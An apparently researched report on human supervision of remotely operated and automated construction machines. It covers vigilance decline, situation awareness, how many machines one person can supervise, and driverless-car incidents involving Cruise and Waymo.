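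Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break restored it fully. This fall is called the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes it as drastic, whereas *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline afterwards. Across many later experiments, detection finished falling within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the drop in the first 15. A supervisor on a four-hour watch would therefore spend almost nine-tenths of the watch at the lower level of detection.

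People are unreliable observers even when they are fresh. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, shows results from three laboratories in which people detected about 67 to 85% of signals at the start and between just over 50% and 75% at the end. In each case, the share of signals they missed at the start was larger than the later drop in detection.

Signals on a construction site can last longer than those in the clock test, which could make them easier to detect. A skipped step of the clock is over in a moment, while a surveyor may stay in the picture for ten seconds, and people detect longer signals more often, up to about four seconds. But signals on a site may also be rarer, and people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rare. Mackworth's volunteers had one about every two minutes, while a supervisor may go weeks without needing to stop a machine.

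Experiments with several displays have produced conflicting results. In one, the performance of people watching three displays declined from the first signal. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. These results make it hard to predict how quickly performance will decline when someone watches a wall of camera feeds.

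### Worse eyesight, more caution or a wandering mind

A supervisor who reports fewer hazards as the watch goes on may have become worse at recognising them, or she may simply want more evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates these with two measures:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of hazards she reports, and *F* is the share of harmless events she wrongly reports. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means she is better at telling hazards from harmless events, and a higher *c* means she is more reluctant to report.

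Suppose a supervisor begins by reporting 85% of hazards and 5% of harmless events, and an hour later reports 70% and 1.5%. Her sensitivity (*d′*) is 2.7 both times, but her response criterion (*c*) has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. She can distinguish hazards from harmless events as well as before, but she now needs to be surer before she reports one.

If she instead stays equally willing to report but daydreams for 18% of the hour, she again reports about 70% of hazards, but her false reports fall only to about 4%. The formula now gives a *d′* of about 2.3, as if her judgement had worsened, although she reported less only because she was not looking for part of the hour.

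*The vigilance decrement* concludes that growing caution is common and that lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity, though it doesn't rule out real losses. The cause matters to a contractor because the remedies differ. Breaks help with a wandering mind and clearer pictures with poor sensitivity. If supervisors have become too cautious about halting a machine, it may help most to stop reprimanding them for unnecessary halts.

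### Losing track of the automation

A roller standing still on the screen may be waiting for material, or its software may have misread the plan. Someone who has followed the last half-hour of work would probably know which.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it takes time to understand the current state of a process. An operator in a process plant remembers the predictions and decisions she has made from the readings, rather than the readings themselves, and these take time to build up. Operators who controlled plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a supervisor who suddenly has to stop a bulldozer has a few seconds to understand the situation and act.

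Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested what happens when automation fails. Participants performed a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and the researchers varied how much control participants kept. When the system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control participants kept strongly influenced how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

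*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight experiment in which a computer located and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. A comparable arrangement on a construction site might be for the software to prepare each machine's next task and the supervisor to approve it before the machine starts.

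Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Bainbridge points out that a controller may counteract a growing fault until it can no longer do so, and the operator sees no trend before then. An unmanned bulldozer on softening ground, for example, might keep correcting its course, so its track looks straight until it slides. A driver would notice how hard the machine was working to stay straight, so the office display should show this as well as the machine's position.

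In cars, awareness seems to depend partly on how drivers use the attention that automation frees. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other tasks while using automation were less aware than in manual driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on workload and on glances away from the road as mixed. A construction supervisor is freer than a driver to look at something else, particularly if she works from home, as Bedrock's advertisement allowed.

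### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they can and leave people with whatever remains. This usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails, which is the hardest part of the job. Automation also removes the routine work through which people learned to do it.

The first manual skills to decline are timing and judging how far to move a control. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may do the same. She may then be unable to tell whether a fault or her own clumsy control is making the machine behave oddly. She also tends to take over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

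Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people understand and remember little of it without practice. She feared that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never gain.

Remote construction may be at that stage now. Bedrock sought experienced machine operators, so its first remote staff should know how a stuck excavator behaves. If automated machines take over the rough digging on which beginners practise, experienced operators will become harder to find. Bainbridge argues from process control and aviation and gives no rate at which skill disappears, so a contractor can't use her paper to work out how often a supervisor needs to drive.

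Operators seem to recognise the danger of monitoring. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them, including the confidence that they could take over if necessary.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Together, these arguments imply that as a system does more by itself, it performs better on a normal day but people cope worse when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

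They ranked each system by its degree of automation. A system is more automated when a computer does more of a given step or takes over later steps, from gathering information to carrying out an action. A camera that outlines a surveyor is less automated than one that recommends a stop, and a bulldozer that brakes by itself is more automated than either. In Johnson's (2025) summary of the result, more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it worsens situation awareness and recovery from failures.

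Automation can reduce accidents even if supervisors handle a smaller share of dangerous situations successfully than manual operators do, as long as those situations become rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a manually driven machine gets into 10 dangerous situations in 10,000 work cycles, and the operator prevents an accident in 9 of them, leaving one accident. An automated machine gets into only 2 in the same number of cycles. If its supervisor prevents an accident in 60% of them, the average is 0.8 accidents. If she prevents an accident in 40%, the average is 1.2, which is worse than manual driving.

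The effects of automation also depend on which steps are automated. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people control a simulated process with different steps automated. Automating the execution of decisions helped during normal operation but harmed recovery after a failure. Awareness was higher when the computer chose between options, so leaving more decisions to people does not always improve their understanding.

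Jamieson and Skraaning argue that such experiments cannot predict performance in complex work, because simple and complex systems differ in kind and the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. They would rather study real work and derive design principles from it. In 2020 they reported that they had not found the trade-off in realistic control-room work. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, had defended the trade-off model against another critic, David Kaber, but accepted that it needed both simplifying and elaborating.

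In the laboratory, experimenters can change the automation and keep the rest of the task the same, so the laboratory results are better evidence that automation itself can cause the loss. The control-room result is more useful for judging whether the loss still occurs in an organisation with trained crews, alarms, procedures and colleagues who can help. It doesn't prove that the trade-off is absent, because realistic work varies so much that a real effect can be hard to detect.

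Remote construction includes both kinds of setting. Kajima's room at Odawara, where several controllers work from a shared plan, resembles a control room. A person watching excavators alone from home is closer to the laboratory setting, so it would be prudent to expect the trade-off there until tests of that arrangement show otherwise.

### Measuring what a supervisor knows

Researchers can test a supervisor's awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask where a surveyor is, whether he is allowed to be there, and which way a bulldozer will move next. These questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, and researchers check the answers against the simulator's record. SAGAT's weakness is that it tests memory, so a supervisor who can't recall where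 the surveyor is gets no credit for knowing which screen to check.

Researchers can instead ask questions while the work continues and the screens stay on, and record how long each answer takes. This is possible on a real site, where nobody can freeze events. But a question about the surveyor prompts the supervisor to look for him, so the test may improve the awareness it is meant to measure.

Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, developed factual questions for people watching driving videos. The questions cover the surroundings, possible hazards, the vehicle's movements and other road users. People did worse on them when a rear-view picture was added, an effect that could easily be missed when choosing displays by how informative they look. Mutzenich also analysed high-confidence correct answers separately, which helps to distinguish knowledge from lucky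 guesses.

Self-ratings are quicker but can be misleading. Chae and colleagues used one such questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in their excavator simulator. It asks people to rate ten things, including how complex and changeable the situation is, how good their information is and how much mental capacity they have to spare. The usual score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

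"Demand" combines the ratings for the situation's instability, variability and complexity, and "supply" is the person's available attention. Suppose one supervisor notices the surveyor near the bulldozer and rates each of the three demands at 5 out of 7. Another misses him, thinks the site is quiet and rates each at 2. If their other ratings are the same, the supervisor who missed the surveyor scores nine points higher.

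A display can also change how present operators feel far more than it changes their performance. In Chae and colleagues' study, participants working on flat ground rated their sense of being present at 6.2 out of 7 with a headset and 3.6 with a single screen, but the choice of display made no significant difference to their performance. Presence is not the same as awareness, and the flat site was so easy that there was little room to improve. Still, a contractor shouldn't buy a display because operators say they feel closer to the site.

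Eye tracking doesn't interrupt supervisors and can show that they never looked at a screen, but not whether they understood what was on it. To find out whether a display improves awareness, contractors should mainly ask supervisors factual questions and observe how they handle staged faults. They should use self-ratings to learn about comfort and workload.

### Breaks, rotation and useful work

Breaks have the strongest evidence among the remedies, but Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would require two people for every desk. Shorter breaks may be enough. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Such breaks would take up about a tenth of the monitoring time, and someone has to cover them because a bulldozer at 10 km/h travels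 more than 80 metres in 30 seconds.

Rotating staff between sites can cause a different problem, because each new supervisor needs time to understand what the machines are doing. If that takes 15 minutes and she leaves after 30, she spends half her watch catching up. Rotating tasks within one site, for example from watching cameras to planning the next loads, would make more sense because she would get a change from the screens without losing her understanding of the work. This follows from combining Mackworth's findings with Bainbridge's, and a contractor should try it on a small scale first.

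Telling people to be alert seems to do little. Mackworth told some volunteers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. Other volunteers improved sharply after a single telephone message encouraging them to try harder, although waiting for the call had lowered their performance overall. Giving people feedback on their performance can also reduce the decline.

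One way to give supervisors feedback is to place a dummy in a camera's view and tell them whether they noticed it. This tests them without making the machine appear faulty. Staged faults could also provide feedback, but Bainbridge warns against artificially making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

Extra work helps a supervisor stay attentive only if it requires thinking about the site. Keeping a log is a traditional way to hold an operator's attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking a supervisor to check every decision a computer makes can make performance worse. She cites a study in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer's decisions added to their workload and the system performed worse. Deciding which machine enters a new area next would be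 a better task, because the supervisor would need to know where people and other machines are.

To maintain manual skills, Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. In Kajima's room at Odawara, a regular turn on the teleoperated backhoe would help each controller keep some of their skill at the levers. It would help less with diagnosing software faults, which needs separate practice. Simulators can help with known faults but can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also suggests teaching general problem-solving strategies. Emergency drills also test the people on site.

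A supervisor could also answer occasional questions that require a prediction, such as where the roller will be in five minutes. She has to know the roller's task and anticipate what might delay it, which exercises all three levels of awareness. The software can check her answer when the time is up and show her whether she was right. No question should appear while an alert is open, because it would distract her from the hazard. The evidence for this practice is indirect, but each question takes only a few seconds. If she gets several wrong in a row, a colleague can watch her machines while she catches up.

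## How many machines one person can supervise

Remote supervision of autonomous machines reduces the number of operators needed only if one person can supervise several machines at once. In Japan, official MLIT policy is for a single operator to manage several machines that follow an automatically generated plan. Each extra machine takes some of the supervisor's attention, so the number one person can safely supervise depends on how often the machines need attention and for how long.

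### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two durations. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable work once she attends to it. One machine takes up *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of her time, and fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

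fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Suppose a bulldozer can spread soil for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes. Fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or six machines. If the supervisor also needs a minute at each switch to recall what the next machine was doing, interaction time rises to 3 minutes and fan-out falls to 4.3, so she can handle four.

Contractors can raise fan-out without getting more work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up.

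Neglect time also depends on the supervisor's judgement. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the gap between actual and perceived neglect time grows. A supervisor who trusts the bulldozer for only 5 of the 10 minutes it can work alone will check it twice as often, which cuts her fan-out from six to three.

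Neglect time measures how long a machine can be left alone before its work suffers, which may be unrelated to how long it can be left alone before someone gets hurt. A bulldozer can spread soil correctly while a surveyor walks up behind it. Fan-out therefore makes sense only for machines that detect people and stop by themselves. If the supervisor has to watch for people, she can neglect the machine for a few seconds at most, and her fan-out is close to one.

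### Requests that arrive together

The formula assumes that each machine needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one, but real requests are irregular. In a standard queueing model, neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes. With six machines, each request waits nearly 3 minutes on average, and about four machines are working on average. With four machines, the wait is 1.3 minutes and about three are working, so the fifth and sixth machines together add about one machine's worth of work.

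A supervisor who is idle most of the day can still face a queue of alerts. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with a single robot, that ten laboratory robots would occupy a shared operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

The worst queues for a supervisor's attention form when one cause affects every machine. Rain makes the haul road slippery for all the trucks, and a faulty software update can reach the whole fleet overnight. Contractors who tried out MLIT's safety rules reported that their automated machines stop when communication is lost. Stopping is the right response for each machine, but it means one failed radio mast can stop them all.

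If six machines stop together and each takes 3 minutes to restart, the last one waits 15 minutes before its turn.

A power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but some asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software.

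Some of the stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as independent. The same would happen on a site with a single haul road. The first truck to call may be stuck behind the last, so a supervisor who answered calls in order would start with the wrong truck. The screen should show which machine is blocking the others.

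Another way to shorten the queue is to let some machines skip it. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), each robot decides whether to wait for the operator or carry on alone and risk failure. Carrying on alone would be reasonable for a dump truck choosing a way round a small heap of soil, but reckless for one that can't tell whether an object is a person.

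### Problems nobody has noticed

A machine can also wait because the supervisor doesn't know it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

*WT* is the time a machine spends in the queue plus the time before the operator notices a problem. If the bulldozers in the earlier example wait 2 minutes each time, fan-out drops from six to three.

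The researchers then measured these waits with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission, in one session with 7 changes of plan and another with 13. Three people worked from a table of the schedule, and three from a graphical timeline. Three more had a timeline that also flagged busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

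Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and waits for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. The second kind made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted number of drones one person could handle in the harder sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software, with the smallest drop for the most automated version. Cuts of that size would reduce a fan-out of six to between two and just under four.

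The advice about busy periods backfired. People who received the advice spent their spare moments trying to perfect the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were currently doing. In the harder sessions, their requests waited longer in the queue than those of people who had the timeline without the advice.

With only three people per version, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers also assumed that anyone who did nothing during a problem had missed it, which may have counted some people who were silently thinking it through. They could not separate the time it takes to reorient when switching between drones, so the one-minute switching time in the bulldozer example remains an assumption. Still, unnoticed problems caused much more waiting than queues did, so a contractor should probably make stopped or struggling machines impossible to overlook before paying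 for faster controls.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The basic formula gives the number of machines that would keep the supervisor busy all the time. In the bulldozer example, each machine takes 2 minutes out of every 12, so four machines occupy her 67% of the time and five occupy her 83%. With the extra minute for switching, four would take 92% of her time, so staying under 70% limits her to three.

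### The ratios companies report

The highest figure for automated construction machines comes from Naruse Dam. Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an entry for a Japanese construction machinery award, states that one controller runs up to seven automated dump trucks there. This figure covers only the trucks.

Waymo publishes a much higher ratio for driverless cars. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). But these staff respond to requests from the cars and do not continuously monitor them.

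| Deployment | Machines per person | What the person does | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kajima's dump trucks at Naruse | Up to 7 | Runs automated trucks | The bulldozers and rollers they serve |
| Kajima's earthworks near Sendai | 6 | Directs two automated machines and four trucks with drivers | The four drivers |
| Obayashi's trial in Fukushima | 3 | Operates three linked autonomous machines | Performance in routine work |
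| Waymo's driverless cars | About 43 | Answers requests | Cars parked or charging, and the number of requests |

For its March 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. This is the most important missing figure, because without it nobody outside the companies can work out how busy the staff are or how many more cars they could handle.

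Conditions at Naruse make a ratio of seven machines per person more plausible than elsewhere. The trucks carry the same material over and over. A conveyor brings it about 800 metres from the mixing plant to the dam, so no outside lorries need to deliver it. The trucks then reverse up to 600 metres to the bulldozers, so they don't have to turn round. 出石 and 浜本 explain that task times vary widely when they depend on individual operators, whereas automated machines are consistent enough for the work to follow the plan. Software also stops the trucks colliding with each other, so the controller doesn't have to keep them apart.

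MLIT's safety rules separate an unmanned area from the areas where people work, with a restricted zone to contain any machine that moves unexpectedly. A supervisor can leave a machine unwatched for much longer when nobody is supposed to be near it.

These ratios leave out work done by people on site. Planthaber, Kühn and colleagues write in *Future Control Stations for Heavy Machinery* that current robots of this kind need experts on site to refuel, charge and maintain them. On the check-dam project in the Yoshino basin, the contractor had one watcher on site for each machine, so moving the operator elsewhere did not reduce the number of people the machines needed.

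### Why a dam's ratio does not transfer

MLIT describes large dams as suitable for trying out new technology because they have vast work yards and involve many repeated processes. Its Naruse dam, for example, is 755 metres long at the crest and contains 4.85 million cubic metres of material. Building an apartment block in a city does not offer the same space or repetition.

The spacing of obstacles affects how long a robot can be left alone, called its neglect time, more than the size of its world does. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with an imaginary robot that drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops for instructions. Making its world larger doesn't change its neglect time if the obstacles are no closer together, but moving them closer together shortens it.

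On a crowded building site, the obstacles also move. An excavator may meet scaffolders, a delivery lorry and a trench that was not there the day before, and each needs more thought than an uneven heap on a dam. If neglect time falls to 3 minutes and interaction time rises to 3, fan-out is two. An average wait of a minute and a half for each request reduces it to 1.7, so one person can supervise only one machine. More machines would also get in each other's way, shortening neglect time further.

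### When software assigns the work

Software that coordinates the machines can reduce the number of decisions the supervisor has to make. With Obayashi's fleet management system, for example, she enters the work to be done and the machines carry it out together.

In *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees*, Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues (2026) go further and let a language model write the plan. When a person types an instruction such as "Load the soil onto a dump truck", the model breaks it into steps for each machine and creates flags, which are shared true-or-false values that indicate when a machine has finished a step. For instance, the truck drives up only after a flag shows that the excavator's arm is in its starting position. A second stage turns the steps into programs for the machines. In simulation, the system succeeded in up to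 93% of the tasks that required several machines to work together, and the researchers also ran it with a real excavator and dump truck.

Flags make it harder to tell why a machine is standing still. On camera, a truck waiting correctly for the excavator looks the same as one waiting for a flag that will never change because a sensor has failed. One stuck flag can also stop every machine that depends on it, so the fan-out formula's assumption that machines are independent no longer holds. The supervisor may get fewer requests from such a system, but she has to understand what several machines are doing to answer each one.

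The display should therefore show what each machine is waiting for, and for how long. A message such as "Truck 3: waiting for excavator to finish, 4 minutes, usually 1" would help the supervisor see where to look. She should also see the next few steps before the machines begin them. Tsutsumi and colleagues let users review the plan and ask for changes, and the model adds a plain-language reason to each step. The reasons make the plan easier to follow, but a step can have a sensible reason and still be unsafe. No one could check every step in Kajima's 12-hour plans, with about 1,500 tasks, so the supervisor should concentrate on places where machines meet or where people may enter.

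### Setting a limit for a particular site

A contractor can start by recording, for a few weeks, when each request arrives, when the supervisor notices it and when the machine is working again. *FleetScape* (2026) shows how to do this for drones. It reports times from three pilot studies for each kind of interaction, from about 5 seconds for a take-off to 51 seconds for changing a route. Taking manual control required 38 seconds, including 5 to regain awareness of the situation. On average, each drone needed attention every 263 seconds.

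The number of machines one person can supervise depends more on the busiest half-hour than on the average workload. Suppose six machines together make 60 requests in a ten-hour shift, and each request takes the supervisor 2 minutes to handle. She is busy 20% of the time on average. But if 12 of those requests come in the half-hour after a downpour, she is busy for 24 of those 30 minutes, or 80%, which is above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer.

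Next, the contractor should test what happens when several machines fail together, using a simulator or an area without people. The trainer could cut the connection to every machine without warning and place a dummy near one that is still moving when the connection returns. The test should record how long the last machine waited, whether the supervisor dealt with the blocking machine first, and whether she saw the dummy.

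The contractor can repeat the test with one more machine each time until another machine adds no output. Olsen and Goodrich recommend this as a realistic measure of fan-out, although it takes many trials. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, described in *Fan-out*, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depends heavily on the task, so it isn't a target for anyone else. The limit on a construction site should be below the number of machines at which the supervisor starts missing hazards, which may happen well before output levels off.

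The longest acceptable stoppage sets a second limit. If all *n* machines stop and each takes *R* minutes to restart, the last one is working again after *n* × *R* minutes. If a stopped truck must not block the site's emergency route for more than 6 minutes and each restart takes 3 minutes, one person can supervise at most two machines. The contractor should use the lowest limit.

The software should enforce the limit, because an overloaded supervisor will have trouble noticing that she is overloaded. For example, when two machines are waiting for help, the software could stop assigning new tasks and let the others finish their current pass and park. *Reverse to Advance* proposes pausing only the robot that needs help, but does not test this with several robots. That would be efficient for an isolated fault, but if two machines report the same fault within a minute, it is safer to assume that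 the others will have it too and stop them first.

Parked machines also need restarting, so the software should release them one at a time. The contractor should repeat the measurements whenever the site layout, the software or the crew changes substantially. Each new phase of work should start with fewer machines than the previous phase ended with.

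## Answering a machine's request for help and taking over control

Most of the risk arises in the brief periods when a machine needs help, because the supervisor hasn't been watching the scene and her answer may set a heavy machine moving. Most of the evidence in this section comes from driverless cars, where failures are best documented.

### From trouble back to work

Suppose an unmanned dump truck meets an object on the haul road that its software can't classify. If the system works well, the intervention request goes like this:

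1. The software detects a problem. Its confidence in a label may be low, two sensors may disagree, or the truck may have stopped making progress, which is when Bedrock's excavator calls.
2. The truck makes a safe stop.
3. It sends the office a request, with pictures and a reason.
4. The supervisor notices the request and opens it.
5. She works out what is happening around the truck.
6. She answers a question, approves a plan, gives a new route or drives the truck herself.
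7. The truck checks her instruction against its own sensors and carries it out.
8. It returns to its normal task while she watches the first few seconds of movement.

Takeover time runs from a machine's request for help until a person can safely control it. Operators needed 38 seconds to take control in the *FleetScape* drone studies. A truck moving at 10 km/h would travel more than 100 metres in that time, so a machine has to stop before it requests help.

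### Four ways to help

The kinds of help differ in how much of the site the supervisor has to understand. The times below are rough estimates for a stopped construction machine:

| Help | Example | What she needs to know | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | "Is the object ahead a person?" | What one object is, and whether it may move | Seconds |
| Approving a plan | Reversing past a parked roller | The whole path, and who could enter it meanwhile | Tens of seconds |
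| Giving a new route | Using the upper haul road | Ground and traffic that the truck's cameras can't show | About a minute |
| Driving directly | Freeing a stuck bucket | Slope, load, the machine's position and the delay | Up to a minute to take over, then the job itself |

In the drone studies, operators took longer to start changing a route than to start driving, perhaps because a route depends on places they aren't looking at.

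The machine still controls its own movement when the supervisor answers its question, approves an action or redirects it, and it can stop if somebody steps into its path. If she takes over the driving, stopping may depend on her, so the machine's detection of people should stay switched on.

A supervisor's one-word answer can release a 40-tonne truck as surely as pushing a lever, for example when the supervisor says "no" to whether a detected object is a person. Such an answer looks like the least demanding kind of help, and a supervisor can give it without much thought.

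### When the request is missing or wrong

A machine whose software is confident and wrong sends no request, just as a missed hazard raises no alert.

A request can also contain the machine's mistake. Suppose the truck's software labels a kneeling surveyor as a heap of soil and displays, "Approve route around soil heap, clearance half a metre?" The supervisor may approve the route because half a metre is enough clearance for soil. Her answer is correct for a soil heap, but the software should have prompted her to identify the object. Automation bias makes her less likely to question the label.

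One remedy is to show her the picture before the label and ask what is in front of the truck. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for objects about the size of a person.

### Cruise: a car that moved before anyone could help

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. Its operator was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

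| Seconds after the car hit her | The car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.78 | Stops | Not known to be connected |
| 1.83 | Moves off to pull over, dragging her | Not known to be connected |
| By 5 | Still pulling over | Connected to video and sound |
| 5.8 | Begins to stop because its wheel speeds don't match | Connected |
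| 8.8 | Comes to rest about six metres further on | Connected |

Just before the impact, the car's laser scanners could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but because it registered a side impact, it directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognise this because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map.

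According to Exponent, the software would have responded the same way even if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, because it treated all objects other than vehicles alike after a collision. Cruise acknowledged in a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground.

Remote staff did not cause the car to move. It stood still for only a twentieth of a second, too short a time for anyone to intervene. In the earlier bulldozer example, the supervisor's command took 2.2 seconds to reach the brakes. If the remote staff had connected after five seconds and reacted as fast, the car would have responded at 7.2 seconds, when it had already been slowing for more than a second.

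The car's software chose the pullover and started it almost immediately, so the car didn't move because remote assistance had called the crash a "minor collision". According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise staff had linked the two while preparing for a meeting with NHTSA the next morning.

It is less clear what the remote staff saw. According to notes by a Cruise employee who interviewed them eight and ten days later, one saw "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never settled exactly what the team saw. Koopman concludes that they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The notes support a weaker conclusion, that they saw the impact and the pullover but may not have realised that the woman was under the car.

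The information reached the rest of the company slowly. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor. At 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, an engineer used data from the remote assistance centre to tell colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

Koopman also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. When a Waymo car later hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called 911 before directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. After an injury on a building site, a remote supervisor should likewise call the emergency services before moving the machine.

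Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote guidance before moving. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design. A contractor will feel similar pressure to clear a blocked haul road, but moving a machine after a suspected collision is much riskier than leaving it where it is.

The dragging ended because the software detected that the car's wheels were turning at different speeds, though it never identified the cause. Without that signal, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Construction machines could use equally crude signals to trigger a stop and a request for help, such as an unexplained jolt or a nearby person vanishing from tracking. Wheels slip all day in mud, so slip alone would be a poor trigger there, but a machine has good reason to stop if its wheels slip just after a person vanishes.

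### Waymo: a wrong answer at a school bus

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty driverless Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus and sent a request for help, which a remote assistant answered incorrectly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Three other vehicles passed it.

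The car sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No" after another vehicle had passed. The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The assistant's answer very probably contributed to this violation, because the car had stopped, asked, and set off after receiving the answer. But the NTSB has not determined the probable cause and does not explain in its account why the assistant said no. The picture may have been unclear, or the assistant may have thought the bus wasn't loading because four vehicles had driven past, so it is too early to blame the violation on carelessness.

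The question may have been harder to answer correctly because it combined two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that it is another kind of bus, that the lights are off, or that the assistant can't see any lights. "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" would be easier to answer and to check. The car's initial assessment was correct, so this failure differs from those in which the question itself contains an error.

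One case doesn't show that remote assistants caused the other school bus violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had identified a software issue that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo knew of 12 related citations between late September and mid-November 2025, and had installed a fix on all affected cars by 17 November.

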